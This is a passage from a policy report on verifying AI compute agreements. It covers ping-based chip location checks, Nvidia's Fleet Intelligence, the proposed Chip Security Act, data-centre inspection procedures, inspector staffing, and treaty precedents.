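An example shows why pings do so well. Suppose companies have exported a million chips to 1,000 foreign sites, and 50 of those sites have passed their chips on to smugglers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate that a global system would need 100 to 500 landmarks at roughly $25,000 a year each. Assume a site visit also costs $25,000.

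| Landmarks | Cost per year | Visits for the same money | Smuggling sites those visits would reach | Pings find more if smugglers fake replies at fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2.5 million | 100 | 5 of 50 | 45 of 50 sites |
| 500 | $12.5 million | 500 | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 sites |

The landmarks can check all 1,000 sites every day, while each inspection visit covers one site once. With 10,000 sites, the landmarks would cost little more, but inspectors would need to make ten times as many visits to keep the same coverage. CSET also expects pings to scale better than inspections as companies deploy more chips.

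The example also shows that visits would become the better value if smugglers learned to fake replies at most sites. Ten million scenarios can cover a wide range of costs and smuggling rates, but nobody yet has good data on how often a capable adversary could fool a ping. CSET's result is therefore stronger evidence about the cost of covering many sites than about how well pings would work against a government.

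IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. At $25,000 per landmark a year, $1 million would pay for only about ten landmarks over four years, so the estimate fits a system concentrated around a few smuggling routes better than a global one. AI Frontiers notes that a targeted system could be smaller and that its operators could rent servers from cloud companies. Even the $12.5 million system would cost $12.50 per chip each year in the example, which is very little for a chip that sells for about $40,000.

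Investigating failed checks could easily cost more than sending the pings. If network faults caused one chip in a thousand to fail its daily check, a million chips would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. Most of those chips would pass the next day, and officials could concentrate on chips that didn't respond for weeks or groups that stopped responding at the same time. Investigating those cases would still require staff, and AI Frontiers describes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that enforces export controls, as badly underfunded.

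CSET recommends a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up its leads. Companies could choose their own method at first, and BIS could impose one after a trial period. Even after several resales, a single body, such as BIS or the chip designers, should know where every chip belongs and report any that are elsewhere. This seems wise, since otherwise a reseller who diverted a chip might be responsible for reporting it. CSET also wants an independent organisation certified by BIS to run the landmarks.

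The researchers think location checks could work at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". They claim only modest benefits, namely that the checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. They also say policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's serious shortcomings.

### What a location leaves out

A ping, like an entry in a register, does not show who is using a chip or for what. Supporters see this as protecting privacy. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that the method would reveal nothing about what happens inside the chip. But inspectors enforcing limits on training would need another way to find out how chips are being used.

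A 32 km margin would also let a state move chips from a declared data centre to an undeclared one across the city without failing the location check. IAPS suggests watching for sudden changes in a chip's usual reply time. Moving a chip 10 km further along the cable would add about 0.1 milliseconds, which a careful verifier might notice. But an operator could hide the change by adding a small delay from the start and removing it when the chips move. Inspectors would still have to visit to confirm that the chips were in the right building.

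A chip without power can't reply to a ping, so none of the roughly 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong could reply until someone installed them. Physical trackers can fill part of this gap. In 2025 American authorities hid them in some shipments of advanced chips, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). But such a tracker locates the shipment rather than the chips themselves, and a smuggler who finds it can leave it behind.

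A chip that doesn't respond to a location check may be in storage, broken, or running in a data centre that its operator has cut off from the internet. A state could claim that working chips are broken, as it could with chips sold before the register existed. The rules should therefore require the owner of an unresponsive chip to produce it, or proof of its destruction, within a fixed time.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

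The largest system in use is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which the company announced in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country chips were in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026).

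Nvidia's position changed considerably in November 2026. Early in the month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covered a report that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring programme to become official partners. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It said the software would let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and that it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

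Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is free and open source (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that it combines server data with communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, so it seems to use the same physical principle as a ping. However, Nvidia's customers run the software themselves. CSET's design is safer on this point because an independent organisation runs the landmarks.

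Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, which makes it a useful large-scale trial. But that is about as many chips as Megaspeed alone imported, and about half a percent of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in Epoch AI's earlier count. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not give a start date for the new requirement, list the chips it covers, or say what would happen to a company that refused.

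Older chips are another gap in coverage. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia supports signed attestation only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which would exclude the H100 and H200. In signed attestation, a chip proves its identity with its key. But according to Transformer, researchers have demonstrated ping-based verification on H100s, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. The older chips therefore appear to have the necessary hardware, and Nvidia might be able to include them through a software update.

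Some resellers seem willing to cooperate. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval to buy chips. He was more worried about the new American rules on remote access, which add more compliance requirements for customers who have already passed background checks.

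### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a proposed American law, would require some form of location check for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House six days later. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the original bill covered chips in export classes 3A090 and 4A090, which contain high-performance AI hardware. Exporters would have to add "chip security mechanisms" before shipping these chips, and report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with them.

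In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version that leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company statements and ping-based signals. These differ greatly in strength. The law would add little verification if Commerce accepted company statements alone, because they are unchecked claims.

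In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, notes two further weaknesses in the bill. It describes on-site audits as "periodic" but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so an operator might have time to bring missing chips back before the auditors arrived. The deadline for Commerce's rule has also slipped, from 180 days after enactment in the original bill to a year. If world computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will more than triple while Commerce prepares the rule.

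The revised text also requires reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. This protects companies from an impossible demand but gives them an incentive to argue that the stronger methods aren't ready.

The bill does not give the US government a way to switch chips off. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A smuggled chip would therefore keep working after failing a check. Investigators would learn where it had last replied and who was responsible for it, which is a good start for an investigation but would not interrupt a training run.

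The Chip Security Act was not law in early December 2026. In November it was one of three chip-security bills senators were considering adding to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of bills restricting chip sales to China in the year-end defence package, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support improves the prospects for chip legislation in general, but negotiators could still drop or weaken the location requirement.

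### Is it "potentially infeasible"?

The chip industry has opposed the bill from early on. Transformer reports that in July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and other groups called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of technical feasibility first. In March 2026 the SIA, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

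Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a sponsor of the House bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account on 12 November. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately the company could carry out the measures. "They never put anything in writing," he said, but in technical discussions their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

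Foster wants the bill to pass, and no document confirms the conversation, but his account fits what Nvidia has done since. Less than three weeks after the interview, the company announced that it would require location software for a whole class of foreign customers. Nvidia would now find it difficult to argue that locating its newer chips is infeasible.

The SIA has a better case for the word "untested". Fleet Intelligence has mostly run for customers who chose to install it, and a smuggler or a government would behave differently. The SIA also represents other chip companies, which may not have keys in their chips or software ready to install. A trial in which independent experts try to fake a chip's location would be more informative than the industry's letters or Foster's recollection.

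The industry would still object on commercial grounds even if the technology worked perfectly. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and the company fears that foreign buyers will see any tracking feature as a back door and turn to suppliers such as Huawei. CAIS Action Fund expects tracking to increase sales, because officials who could check where chips went might approve more exports. Both outcomes are plausible, depending on the buyer. A cloud company in Malaysia that needs an American licence has a reason to accept the software, while a Chinese company that can buy from Huawei has much less reason to do so.

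## Giving inspectors access to data centres

A ping can locate a chip to within tens of kilometres, but an inspector has to enter the building to confirm that the chip is in its declared rack. Most plans therefore include on-site inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten found them in seven of the eight proposals for international AI agreements they compared. They also found challenge inspections in six and tamper-proof cameras in five.

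*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as ready to use today, though labour-intensive. The most demanding kind of audit would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception. The paper cites a judgement that such an audit is not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.

Operators and host states have good reasons to refuse entry to outsiders. The usual compromise is managed access, in which inspectors enter under agreed limits on what they may see. Wasil and colleagues describe the aim as giving inspectors enough access to verify that nobody is running an unauthorised training job, but not enough to see exactly what the chips are doing.

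### Routine, continuous and challenge inspections

Routine inspections are visits to declared sites on a schedule or under a yearly quota. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed 18 a year, in which inspectors counted warheads on missiles and weapons on bombers. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*).

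Under continuous inspection, inspectors stay at the site. The MIRI draft would require this at every declared facility. Scher and colleagues point out that American meat plants may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present.

A challenge inspection follows a suspicion. One state asks for it at short notice, and the place may be one that nobody declared.

### Why notice and randomness matter

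An operator that had hidden 13,000 extra H100s in a declared data centre, enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations, would have to remove 1,625 servers of eight chips each. Ten crews, each removing a server every half hour, would need about 81 hours. With 24 hours' notice they could remove 3,840 chips before inspectors arrived, and with two hours' notice only 320. The IAEA already inspects at such short notice. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on safeguards activities in 2019* records 149 visits that year under a right of access within 24 hours, and in some cases within two.

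Giving operators only short notice of an inspection does much less to protect evidence of how the chips were used. An operator can stop a forbidden training run in seconds and delete its logs in minutes, before any inspector could arrive. The logs therefore have to be tamper-evident from the start.

Randomness matters because a cheat can plan around a timetable. If inspectors come every 91 days, a 90-day run that starts the morning after a visit will finish before the next one. If the inspectorate instead draws lots each day, with the odds set to give four visits a year on average, the chance that at least one visit falls during the run is:

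1 − (1 − 4/365)^90 ≈ 63%

With the same number of visits, the operator's risk of being caught rises from zero to almost two in three. But a cluster of 100,000 H100s can do 10^26 operations in about 12 days, which leaves inspectors far less time to catch a training run of that size.

| Surprise visits a year, on average | Chance of a visit during a 90-day run | Chance of a visit during a 12-day run |
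|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 3% |
| 4 | 63% | 12% |
| 12 | 95% | 33% |

Even monthly surprise visits would miss two thirds of the 12-day runs. The largest clusters therefore need continuous inspection, while occasional visits may be enough for clusters that would need months to break the rules. The IAEA applies a similar principle to states. According to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency's analysts estimate how long a state would need to complete each possible route to a weapon, and the agency checks routes more often and more intensively when they take less time or involve more sensitive material.

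Annual quotas can undo some of the benefit of random inspections. Once the inspectorate has used its last visit of the year, the operator knows it won't be inspected again until January. The inspectorate could hold back one visit until the end of December, or negotiators could set the quota as an average over several years.

### A visit from notice to departure

No AI inspectorate exists, so the following procedure combines practices from nuclear and chemical inspections with published proposals. It assumes five inspectors and a declared site with 100,000 chips.

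A visit starts when the inspectorate tells the host state and the operator which site it will inspect and who the inspectors are. The host worries that some inspectors work for a foreign intelligence service, and the operator worries about losing computing time. To reduce the risk of spying, states can vet a pool of inspectors in advance, and the inspectorate can then pick a team from it without asking the states again. The operator can use the notice period to save a copy of any training run in progress, so that it loses hours of work at most if the run is interrupted.

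Guards search the inspectors at the entrance and keep their phones and laptops. The guards should search the inspectors again on the way out, because a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, which is enough to store a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each.

Each side distrusts instruments supplied by the other. The operator fears that the inspectors' scanner contains a recorder, while the inspectors fear that the operator's scanner would give false readings. One solution is for the inspectors to bring two identical scanners. The operator picks one for them to use and keeps the other to take apart.

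Escorts stay with the inspectors throughout. They protect the equipment and customers' privacy, but they can also stall the inspection. The agreement should set a time limit for opening any door, perhaps half an hour, and let inspectors report a longer delay as a refusal of access.

The team then compares the building with the declared floor plan, as in the design checks described earlier. This comparison could reveal to competitors how the operator arranges and connects its chips, and to saboteurs where the backup power is. To limit this risk, the plan can stay on site and the operator can cover racks and cable labels. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows similar measures during a challenge inspection, when a site may cover sensitive displays, log off its computers and ask inspectors to choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If the operator won't open a room, it could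 offer other evidence, such as a meter reading that shows the room draws too little power for a cluster.

Operators fear downtime most during counting. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors might look only at randomly chosen chips or racks, to check for tampering with the remote monitoring. On the earlier assumptions about sampling, five teams would take about four days to do 300 checks, or 75 trays a day. At the failure rate assumed there, the site already loses five or six chips on an ordinary day, so the inspection would cause roughly fourteen times the usual disruption. Spare trays would reduce this, as would doing some of the checks during maintenance, provided the inspectors still choose which trays to open.

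The operator's technician should switch off each tray, open it and remove any storage drives. The chip's working memory loses its contents without power, so no model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) remain for an inspector to copy. The inspectors read only the serial numbers.

A complete inventory would be much slower. Equinix's *Physical audit of assets at DB1 and DB9 data centres* (2026) describes an audit of every physical asset at two Irish sites, including customers' cabinets and connections. The audit was due to run from November 2025 to April 2026, even though Equinix was using its own staff in its own buildings.

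When the count agrees with the declaration, the inspectors seal the trays and check the cameras. A camera that sent live pictures abroad would alarm operators. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras that inspectors could check on site, and note that data centres already have security cameras. The new ones could point at doors and loading docks without showing screens or keyboards. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes giving third parties access to such cameras and combining them with chips that can prove their identity and which code they run.

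Records are the most sensitive part of the visit. Wasil and colleagues would have inspectors examine chip activity logs and evidence of large training runs, which could reveal customers' business and a developer's methods. To limit what is revealed, the operator can replace customers' names with codes and show dates, chip numbers and totals instead of contents. It can also give the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of the full log, a short number that would change if anyone altered it. The inspectors then pick a few entries at random, and the operator reveals only those, with proof that they come from the same log.

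Before they leave, the inspectors write down what they counted and what didn't match, and both sides sign the report. The operator may check it for secrets but should not be able to delete any numbers. Inspectors and operators need to practise all this. In 2010 and 2011, the United States and Britain rehearsed the monitored dismantling of a nuclear warhead, with participants playing hosts and inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that the exercise showed how easily the participants' confidence in the process could be disrupted. Rehearsals in working data centres would cost little and would help find such problems before a treaty depends on the inspections.

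Military and intelligence sites will need tighter limits on inspectors' access than commercial ones. Scher and colleagues would allow foreign inspectors less physical access there and rely more on automated checks. This is probably unavoidable, but inspections of the sites most likely to hold a secret project would then depend most on equipment that engineers have yet to prove against a hostile state.

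### The arms control record

The closest precedent for a permanent inspector presence is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left to make sure none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, begins with this story and then analyses 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using data from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre.

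Thirty inspectors living at a single factory amount to 10,950 inspector-days a year. In 2023 the IAEA spent 14,302 days in the field on 3,136 verifications worldwide. Monitoring the one factory therefore took about three quarters as many days a year as all of the IAEA's field work in 2023.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the IAEA's workload at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. The agency's own figures agree, but its totals of 1,367 places for 2023 and "over 1300" for 2024 include "locations outside facilities", which hold only small amounts of nuclear material. This is why the totals are much higher than the 700 or so nuclear facilities mentioned earlier. In 2023, each place received an average of 2.3 verifications and 10.5 days of field work. The agency also maintained 1,376 cameras, verified 26,000 seals and received data remotely from 165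 facilities.

In the Uppsala data, bilateral treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and inspectors from an institution 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties use inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time. Two states can easily arrange to inspect each other, but a hundred states would need arrangements between 4,950 pairs. A neutral secretariat avoids this, and governments find its conclusions harder to dismiss as political.

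Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national inspectors. The ratios are imprecise, because 4.9% of at most 99 mechanisms is fewer than five. But the pattern makes sense, since a permanent organisation can maintain cameras and data links for decades.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty would need a new inspectorate. They would model it on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 100 inspectors. The inspectorate would start with continuous monitoring, using power-grid data, chip exports, patterns in cloud use and information that companies volunteer. Inspectors would then visit sites to follow up anomalies, and would visit the most important sites routinely. If the first agreement is between the United States and China alone, the two countries would probably send their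 own inspectors, at least at first.

Older treaties also protected a state's ability to watch from outside. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that agreements from SALT I to New START authorised national technical means, such as satellites, and banned interference with them. In the Uppsala data, all ten clauses against interference and all seven bans on concealment come from bilateral treaties. An AI treaty could easily copy these provisions. For instance, it could forbid operators to hide cooling towers from satellites, which would help the inspectorate decide where to send people.

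*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), a second Uppsala study, is less encouraging about how much access states will grant. It scores the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score reflects the number of mechanisms in each agreement, how deep access goes, who inspects, whether states can refuse a visit, and how much of a weapon's life cycle the checks cover. It also takes national technical means into account.

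| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (JCPOA) | 48.82 |
| Open Skies | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions, such as the treaty on biological weapons, which has almost no verification even though the weapons are extremely dangerous. Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain the exceptions better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks because each had the same incentive and ability to demand them of the other. Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and triggered checks to transfer to AI fairly easily, but they expect deep access to systems and training data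 to be much harder to justify.

The ranking depends partly on weights that the researchers chose, and it measures the agreements' written terms, not whether the checks worked. The Iran deal scores well, for example, although the United States later left it. The top three agreements are all between Washington and Moscow, which is mildly encouraging for a bilateral AI deal but discouraging for a global one.

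Good inspection procedures also take a long time to negotiate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that the IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency's founding. If AI computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would increase more than five-million-fold in that time. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to start with rough rules and revise them.

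### When nobody asks, or the host refuses

States can demand a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but none has done so since it took effect in 1997, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that states hold back when a great power backs the suspected state. That probably explains some cases, but it can't explain them all, because nobody has challenged a state without such backing either.

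States have preferred less confrontational routes than challenge inspections. The OPCW has carried out special missions in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and elsewhere under other arrangements. In March 2026 France submitted a joint request for clarification under Article IX, which also allows challenge inspections, and in May it sent a further note about the request, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

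When an inspection right goes unused, states also tend to neglect the practical arrangements for it. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states had not named an airport or other entry point for inspectors, and only 94 had given any information on clearing the inspectors' aircraft. Forty-nine had not arranged the two-year visas that the convention requires, so a team could be held up waiting for visas even though an inspection needs only a few hours' notice.

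Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let unusual computing data trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would remove the political obstacle, but false alarms could overwhelm the inspectorate. In the earlier example of 5,000 undeclared sites, about 700 innocent ones set off at least one signal. Inspecting them all would take 49,000 inspector-days if each visit needed ten inspectors for a week. Requiring two signals instead of one would cut this to about 2,900. Automatically requesting an explanation first, and visiting only if the answer is poor, would take even less of the inspectors' time.

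The host may also refuse access. Inspectors can quickly lose their knowledge of a site, as happened in Iran. The IAEA stopped all field verification there in February 2026 because of the war, and by June it had resumed work only at the Bushehr power plant (IAEA 2026). By then it had had no access to the nuclear sites attacked in June 2025 for almost a year. In a statement to the agency's board, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the UK government blamed Iran for preventing inspections and said the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material it could not verify, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

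After a long gap in access, inspectors have to rebuild the inventory, because the old seals and camera footage no longer account for everything. With AI chips, a much shorter gap could matter, since a large cluster can finish a forbidden run in less than two weeks. The agreement should therefore specify what happens if inspectors can't get in for more than a day or two.

### How many inspectors it would take

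The IAEA has a core group of over 275 inspectors, who together spend more than 14,000 days a year in the field, or about 52 days each. Travel, preparation, reports, training and leave take up the rest of the year. The table compares three levels of effort, and the first two assume that AI inspectors would also spend 52 days a year in the field.

- The lightest gives each site the IAEA's average of 10.5 inspector-days a year.
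- The middle level gives each site four visits a year, each by five inspectors for five days. Every year one site in 20 also gets a challenge inspection by ten people for a week. This comes to 103.5 inspector-days per site.
- The heaviest keeps one inspector on duty at all times. That takes 1,095 eight-hour shifts a year and, as before, five staff per site. Each works about 219 shifts, far more than 52, because resident inspectors don't travel from site to site.

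| Sites | IAEA average | Four visits a year plus challenges | Continuous presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,050 days; 20 inspectors | 10,350 days; 200 inspectors | 109,500 days; 500 inspectors |
| 500 | 5,250 days; 100 inspectors | 51,750 days; 1,000 inspectors | 547,500 days; 2,500 inspectors |
| 2,000 | 21,000 days; 400 inspectors | 207,000 days; 4,000 inspectors | 2.2 million days; 10,000 inspectors |

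On the rough estimates given earlier, about 60 sites have more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, 290 have more than 10,000, and 1,400 have more than 1,000. The first group would fit within the table's row for 100 sites, and the second within the row for 500. At the middle level, 100 sites would need nearly as many inspectors as the IAEA has, and 2,000 sites would need about fifteen times the IAEA's number.

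Seals greatly reduce the number of inspectors needed. If three inspectors can check the seals at a site in three days, four visits take 36 inspector-days instead of 100. An inspectorate with 500 sites could keep someone permanently at the 60 largest and make quarterly seal checks at the other 440. Including challenge inspections, it would need about 640 inspectors, which is large by arms control standards but small compared with the industry it would inspect.

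Recruiting inspectors may be harder than paying for them. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at frontier companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Fewer private employers compete for nuclear and chemical inspectors.

The gap matters less than it appears for most inspection jobs. A data-centre technician can check seals and serial numbers, an electrical engineer can trace power lines, and an auditor can compare delivery records. Only a minority of inspectors would need to recognise a falsified training log, but people with that skill are the ones AI companies want to hire. Companies could lend some of their engineers, but an engineer who expects to return to a company in two years has a reason not to offend it.

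The OPCW's experience suggests that an AI inspectorate should avoid short contracts. OPCW inspectors may serve at most seven years, which makes it difficult to keep the right mix of skills. In November 2024 member states allowed the organisation to rehire former inspectors, and it reports a noticeable improvement. Besides chemistry, its training includes courses in investigative interviewing and diplomatic negotiation. An AI inspectorate would need similar courses and would have to update its technical training more often, because data-centre equipment changes every year or two.

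### Daley's argument that better assurance exposes more secrets

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections, which could also be used for spying. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

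Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses this episode to argue that inspections of AI computing could run into a vicious circle. Mark Daley is the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada. His test case is an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and let the other side monitor them. The argument runs as follows:

1. A large cluster may serve commercial, scientific, intelligence and military users at once, so checking for a forbidden run means looking at equipment that also does secret but permitted work.
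2. The evidence that shows compliance also shows other things, such as how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.
3. Better AI tools can extract more secrets from the same evidence, including evidence that the other side collected years earlier.
4. The inspected state therefore assumes the worst and restricts access.
5. Restricted access leaves more doubt about whether the state is complying.
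6. Science can estimate the remaining doubt, but politicians decide how much is acceptable, and opponents of the agreement can use the doubt to demand stricter checks.
7. Stricter checks need more access, which makes the fear of spying worse.

Daley concludes that a technically better monitor could make an agreement harder to reach.

A calculation shows why step six is plausible. If five of a year's 50 ambiguous tremors were secret tests, three random inspections would have a 28% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. Better seismology would raise both figures by reducing the number of ambiguous tremors, but governments would still have to judge whether a chance such as 28% was enough.

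Engineers mostly dispute step two. They think they can separate the evidence of compliance from the secrets, and nuclear research gives them some support. To confirm that an object is a real warhead, inspectors can pass neutrons through it and compare the result with the result from a trusted example. The full measurement is so detailed that it might reveal the weapon's design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a working device that counts only the neutrons arriving within set time windows. The device has no software or programmable parts, so either side has much less to secretly alter.

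An AI version would have to filter far more complicated information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every data cable entering or leaving a data centre. The taps record only fingerprints of the traffic. An auditor can later pick some fingerprints and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks the data without showing it to the auditor. The design needs no processor that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration device. The system would cover only the cables with taps on them, so inspectors would still have to search the building for others.

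*If you can't trust then verify* proposes a simpler scheme called a "Glass Perimeter". Both sides jointly watch a building, and optical splitters give each side a copy of all data that enters or leaves it. The author says the proposal is at an early stage.

Limiting what inspectors learn also partly addresses step three. A device that answers only yes or no once a week reveals at most 52 bits of information a year. The answers must come on a fixed schedule, since their timing could otherwise show when a laboratory starts and stops its experiments. But this limits only what the device reveals. Daley points out that an intelligence agency can combine even a narrow answer with satellite images and data on hiring and power use, and no agreement can prevent that.

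The history of arms control is evidence against step four as a general rule. At Votkinsk and in Utah, two hostile powers let each other's inspectors live beside their missile factories because each wanted the same access to the other. Daley accepts that states may agree when both gain from the warning, but he doubts that a country would agree if it expected a lead in AI to become permanent. Votkinsk is not evidence that it would.

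Daley's remedies aim to slow the circle. Under the first, which he calls "filterability", technical experts would specify and test everything a monitoring system could reveal, and the inspected side would be able to audit what the other side kept. He also wants experts from both sides to test possible ways of cheating before negotiators fix their positions, so that opponents can't present every imaginable trick as a fatal flaw. Scientists spent two decades on such work for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and Daley says that pace is far too slow for AI.

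His argument applies much more strongly to checking what chips compute, which could expose a laboratory's most valuable methods, than to counting them. A count reveals the chips' number, type and arrangement, and companies already advertise some of this. States could therefore agree on counting first and leave the more intrusive checks until the filters have survived serious attacks.

*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort for cases where neither side trusts the filters. States would switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm it. The inspectors would learn very little from idle chips, but the owner would lose all the income from running existing AI services on them.

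## Clusters that answer to more than one government

Inspections are simplest when one company owns the chips, runs the building and trains the model, all in one country. Many large clusters are not set up this way, so an inspectorate may need records, access or help from companies in several countries.

Suppose a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 H100s is in Johor, the Malaysian state closest to Singapore. An American company designed the chips. A finance company in Singapore owns them and leases them to a Malaysian cloud firm, which runs the data centre and rents the whole cluster to a French AI developer. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, the cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days.

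### What each party knows

| Party | In the example | What it knows | Who can compel it to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | American company | Chip types, serial numbers, first buyer | The United States |
| Owner | Singaporean finance company | Purchase records, lease terms, who pays | Singapore |
| Operator | Malaysian cloud firm | Racks, repairs, power use, customer accounts | Malaysia |
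| Tenant | French developer | Code, data and purpose of the training run | France |
| Host state | Malaysia | Permits, customs entries, grid connections | Nobody, unless it has signed a treaty |

The tenant knows most about what the chips are doing, but its staff and records may be thousands of kilometres from the building. If the chips are in Malaysia and the tenant's engineers are in Paris, Malaysian officials could enter the data centre and find code that only those engineers can explain. French officials could question the engineers but not inspect the chips.

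The operator is the best source of early warnings. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a 2026 memo by Tang and Tran from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that cloud companies already meter use for billing and can in principle cut off a customer immediately. But if the French developer let another company use its account, the operator might see only one French customer.

American officials would struggle to force a Malaysian company to answer questions, but they can stop it from buying more American chips. This threat works well while the company needs those chips, but weakens once it can buy similar ones from Huawei.

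### Who declares, who enters and who acts

Four governments could reasonably list the Johor cluster. It stands in Malaysia, a Singaporean company owns it, a French company uses it, and its chips appear in American sales records. An inspectorate that added up the four lists would count 80,000 chips instead of 20,000. To avoid this, the operator should declare the cluster to Malaysia, and only Malaysia should include it in a national declaration. The other governments can supply records for the same serial numbers as a check. The French developer should declare the training run separately, because the operator may not know what the run is for.

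Malaysian officials can enter the building under Malaysian law. American or French officials need Malaysia's permission, and international inspectors can enter only if Malaysia has joined the agreement or invited them. The developer can promise access to its own code and logs but not to the building, which someone else owns.

Several countries' secrecy laws apply at once. Malaysian law governs the operator's records. European data protection law covers personal data that the French developer handles, even on servers in Johor. A 1968 French law forbids companies from giving foreign authorities commercial or technical information as evidence, except through channels set up by treaty. The developer could therefore break French law by answering an American investigator directly. A verification treaty could provide such a channel.

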